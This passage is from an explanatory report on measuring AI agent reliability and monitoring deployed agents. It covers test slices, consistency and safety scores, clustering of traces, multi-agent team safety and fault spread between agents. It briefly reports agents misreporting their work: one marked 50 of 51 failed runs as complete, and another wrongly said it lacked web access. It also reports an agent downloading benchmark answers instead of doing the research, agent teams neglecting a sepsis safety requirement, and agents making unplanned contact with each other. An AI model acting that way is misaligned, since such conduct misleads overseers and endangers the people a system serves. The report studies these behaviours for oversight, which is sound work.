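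Each layer's share depends on how many tests someone wrote for it, not on how often customers use it. For example, a filter might process every request but account for 5% of the tests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fall of a few points is easy to dismiss as noise. But their suite has no noise, so any score below 100% means something has changed, even though the overall score doesn't show what. The argument applies better to tests that call the language model. If 238 such tests normally passed 90% of the time, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, more than the effect of the broken filter.

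Some overall scores don't dilute faults in this way. *AgentLTL* (2026), which describes a method for checking whether agents follow required procedures, treats a model's accuracy as the product of the pass rates of successive layers. If every task has to get through six layers that each work 99% of the time, 94% of tasks succeed, but if one layer drops to 50%, only 48% do. Dilution is a problem when each test exercises only one part of the system, or when few tasks need the broken part.

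### Faults outside the slices

A slice can't reveal a fault that none of its tests cover. Four of the 23 slices in the ordering agent's suite had no tests, including the one for the step that places an order once the customer confirms it. Zhang and colleagues mark these four slices as "uncovered" instead of giving them a perfect score.

That step had already failed in real use. After a fix to stop the agent from placing unconfirmed orders, it failed to place confirmed ones in roughly half of rounds during the affected period. The overall score from a language model that judged live conversations barely changed, and people discovered the fault only by reading the conversations. The judge probably did not detect the failures. Dilution is a less likely explanation, because a fault this common should noticeably lower any accurate score.

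Zhang and colleagues also recreated two faults they had fixed in the past, and neither changed any slice's score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that slices can locate the kinds of fault their designers anticipated, but it doesn't show that they can locate unforeseen ones.

### Repeat runs and severe errors

A single score per task can also hide variation between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models at Princeton University on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and calculated

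consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Repeat runs reveal differences between agents with the same accuracy, as they did between the even system and the concentrated one. One agent might always complete the same 60% of tasks, while another has a 60% chance of completing each task. Over five runs, the first would succeed every time on 60% of tasks, and the second on about 8%. A customer who needs the same job done every day could rely only on the first agent, and only for some jobs.

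Outcome consistency was low across the 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly. With five runs per task, the consistency estimate for any one task is rough, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

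Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They report a separate safety score instead:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. This score is still an average, so an agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks and an agent with serious violations on 1% both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, which would distinguish the two agents.

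In the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and serious violations were rare but did occur. The test is too small to measure the rate of very rare violations. Even if 130 independent runs produced no serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and the test's five runs of the same 26 tasks are not fully independent. Estimating lower rates requires many more runs or the kind of tail forecast that Jones and colleagues tested.

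### Finding patterns across many traces

A trace is the record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Comparing many traces can reveal faults for which nobody has defined a slice. OpenAI and the consultancy Slalom have published a procedure for doing this:

1. Grade each run on questions such as whether the final decision was sound and whether the right specialist agents took part.
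2. Condense the trace into a short text that covers the task, the handoffs between agents and the outcome.
3. Convert the texts into lists of numbers, as in the study of Moltbook posts, and group those that are close together.
4. Rank the groups by how common and how severe they are.
5. Check whether a group is concentrated in one type of task. If it accounts for 5% of all the analysed runs but 20% of those involving a change of supplier, its "lift" is 4.
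6. Start from the event where the problem became visible and work backwards to find earlier events that recur across the group.

The example data come from 1,000 simulated orders for electric cars, 992 of which have usable traces. The example therefore shows how the procedure works but not how well it finds faults in a real service.

The procedure is also better suited to common faults than rare ones. By default, a group needs at least 24 runs, so a fault that affected ten runs would not get a group of its own. The severity weights for a run's outcome range only from 1 to 3, so a common minor fault can easily rank above a rare severe one. The grouping normally includes only runs that already show some sign of a problem, so it depends on the grading in the first step.

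Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for that grading. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) describes one set of real traces in which the agent had marked its task as complete in 50 of 51 failed runs. In another set, agents in 17 separate runs tried the same useless setting to repair a spreadsheet. Each attempt looked reasonable on its own, and the shared mistake was visible only when the runs were compared. The paper also describes an agent that downloaded a benchmark's answers instead of doing the research, but did so too rarely to make the average accuracy look unusual.

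*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) gives an example from a deployed agent service, where grouping similar steps from many runs revealed a set of nearly identical login failures, all caused by one revoked credential. Someone investigating each run separately might have treated this one incident as many unrelated problems.

Some shared failures may come from the benchmark rather than the agents. In one test, Dar had four agents judge 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code. All four were marked wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. But nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, and Dar suspects that the benchmark's answers for it may be wrong. Without that repository, the agents still shared 309 errors, compared with an expected 65.

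### Safe alone, less safe in a team

A system may not be safe even if every component passes its own tests. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team in which a manager agent divided the same job among eight coding agents. All agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program that decided whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who might have sepsis. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

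Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 points lower than a single agent, and teams running on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 scored about 35 points lower. The gaps for two less capable models were 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on a different task, would therefore not have predicted how safe a team would be.

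Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team often finished their own part without running the whole program on real data. When they noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, they were less likely than a single agent to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

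This statistical adjustment doesn't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. A language model identified them from the transcripts. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, but it also knew each run's final score, which may have influenced it. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes raised the team's score in the sepsis task by an average of 32 points. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points and the document alone by 15, but each was less consistent across models. In the news task, the combination brought four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent's score, while Opus 4.6 remained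 8 points behind.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat closed part of the sepsis gap for the two most capable models but was unreliable overall. The experiments used only Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and set-up. The safer programs generally did worse on the business goal, so the remedy changed the team's priorities rather than simply making it better at the job.

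### The cost of more slices

Measuring more slices creates statistical problems, such as more false alarms. If a company tracks 1,000 slices and uses an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it will get about 50 alarms even when nothing has changed.

Each slice's score is also imprecise. For a slice with a true pass rate of 90% and 50 runs, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042,

or about 4 points. If the runs' failures have a correlation of 0.1, the variance formula for correlated instances raises this to about 10 points.

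A stricter alarm would miss real faults. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 slices below 5%, the company would have to set the threshold at 16 failures in a slice's 50 runs, when 5 are normal. A slice whose pass rate had dropped to 80% would average about 10 failures and set off the alarm only about 3% of the time.

It is often better to keep the sensitive alarm and repeat the test on new runs for only the slices that set it off. This would reduce about 50 false alarms to two or three and add 2,500 runs to the original 50,000. A live conversation with Lumivate's agent typically takes 73 seconds, so the original 50,000 alone would take about 1,000 hours if run one after another. The tests without a language model take 2.4 seconds in total and have no sampling error, but they can't check anything that the model writes.

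Searching for patterns after the fact has the same problem. OpenAI's example ranks combinations of order type and behaviour by lift, and includes combinations with as few as five runs. A count of five has a random error of about 45%, so chance will put some combinations near the top of the list.

### Clusters formed by contact

Slices group runs by features chosen in advance, such as task type or model version. A cluster formed by contact consists of agents that read the same file or one another's messages but may have nothing else in common.

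Suppose 1,000 agents work on 20 types of task, with 50 agents on each. A shared file contains a wrong instruction, and one agent from each type of task reads it and fails. No other agent fails. The failure rate is then 2% overall and 2% for every type of task, so no type stands out. But the failure rate is 100% among agents that read the file and zero among the rest.

Grouping traces by similar text can also miss such a cluster. If one agent records a wrong stock figure, a second might sell an item that is out of stock and a third might reorder something the company already has. These two later failures share a cause, but their traces may look different. OpenAI's procedure follows handoffs between agents within one order but treats separate orders as separate cases, and Dar notes that Taxi needs further work to support multi-agent systems.

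To find a cluster formed by contact, an operator needs records of:

- whose output each agent read, and when
- which files, tools and services each agent used, and in which version
- when each agent first went wrong, as well as whether it eventually failed.

The operator can use these records to compare agents on the same type of task. If 30% of agents that read a failing agent's output then fail, compared with 1% of agents that read a successful agent's output, the failure may be spreading. The records also help estimate the reproduction number. They must include successful runs, because otherwise the operator can't tell how many agents read the faulty output without failing.

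The timing of failures helps show whether they spread between agents or share a cause. When someone revokes a credential, every run that needs it starts to fail at the same moment, whichever messages the agents have read. When a mistake passes between agents, each agent fails only after reading the faulty output. That order doesn't prove that the mistake spread through contact, because agents already in trouble may seek one another out, as many did on the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026.

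The records should come from the system itself where possible, because agents can be wrong about what they did or could do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) recommends checking claims such as "I fetched it" against the state of the agent's workspace. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages by running a script.

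As the message board showed, operators need these records even for agents that are supposed to work separately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes other test runs whose agents made contact through public code repositories. A log of only the messages that agents were supposed to exchange would have omitted those contacts.
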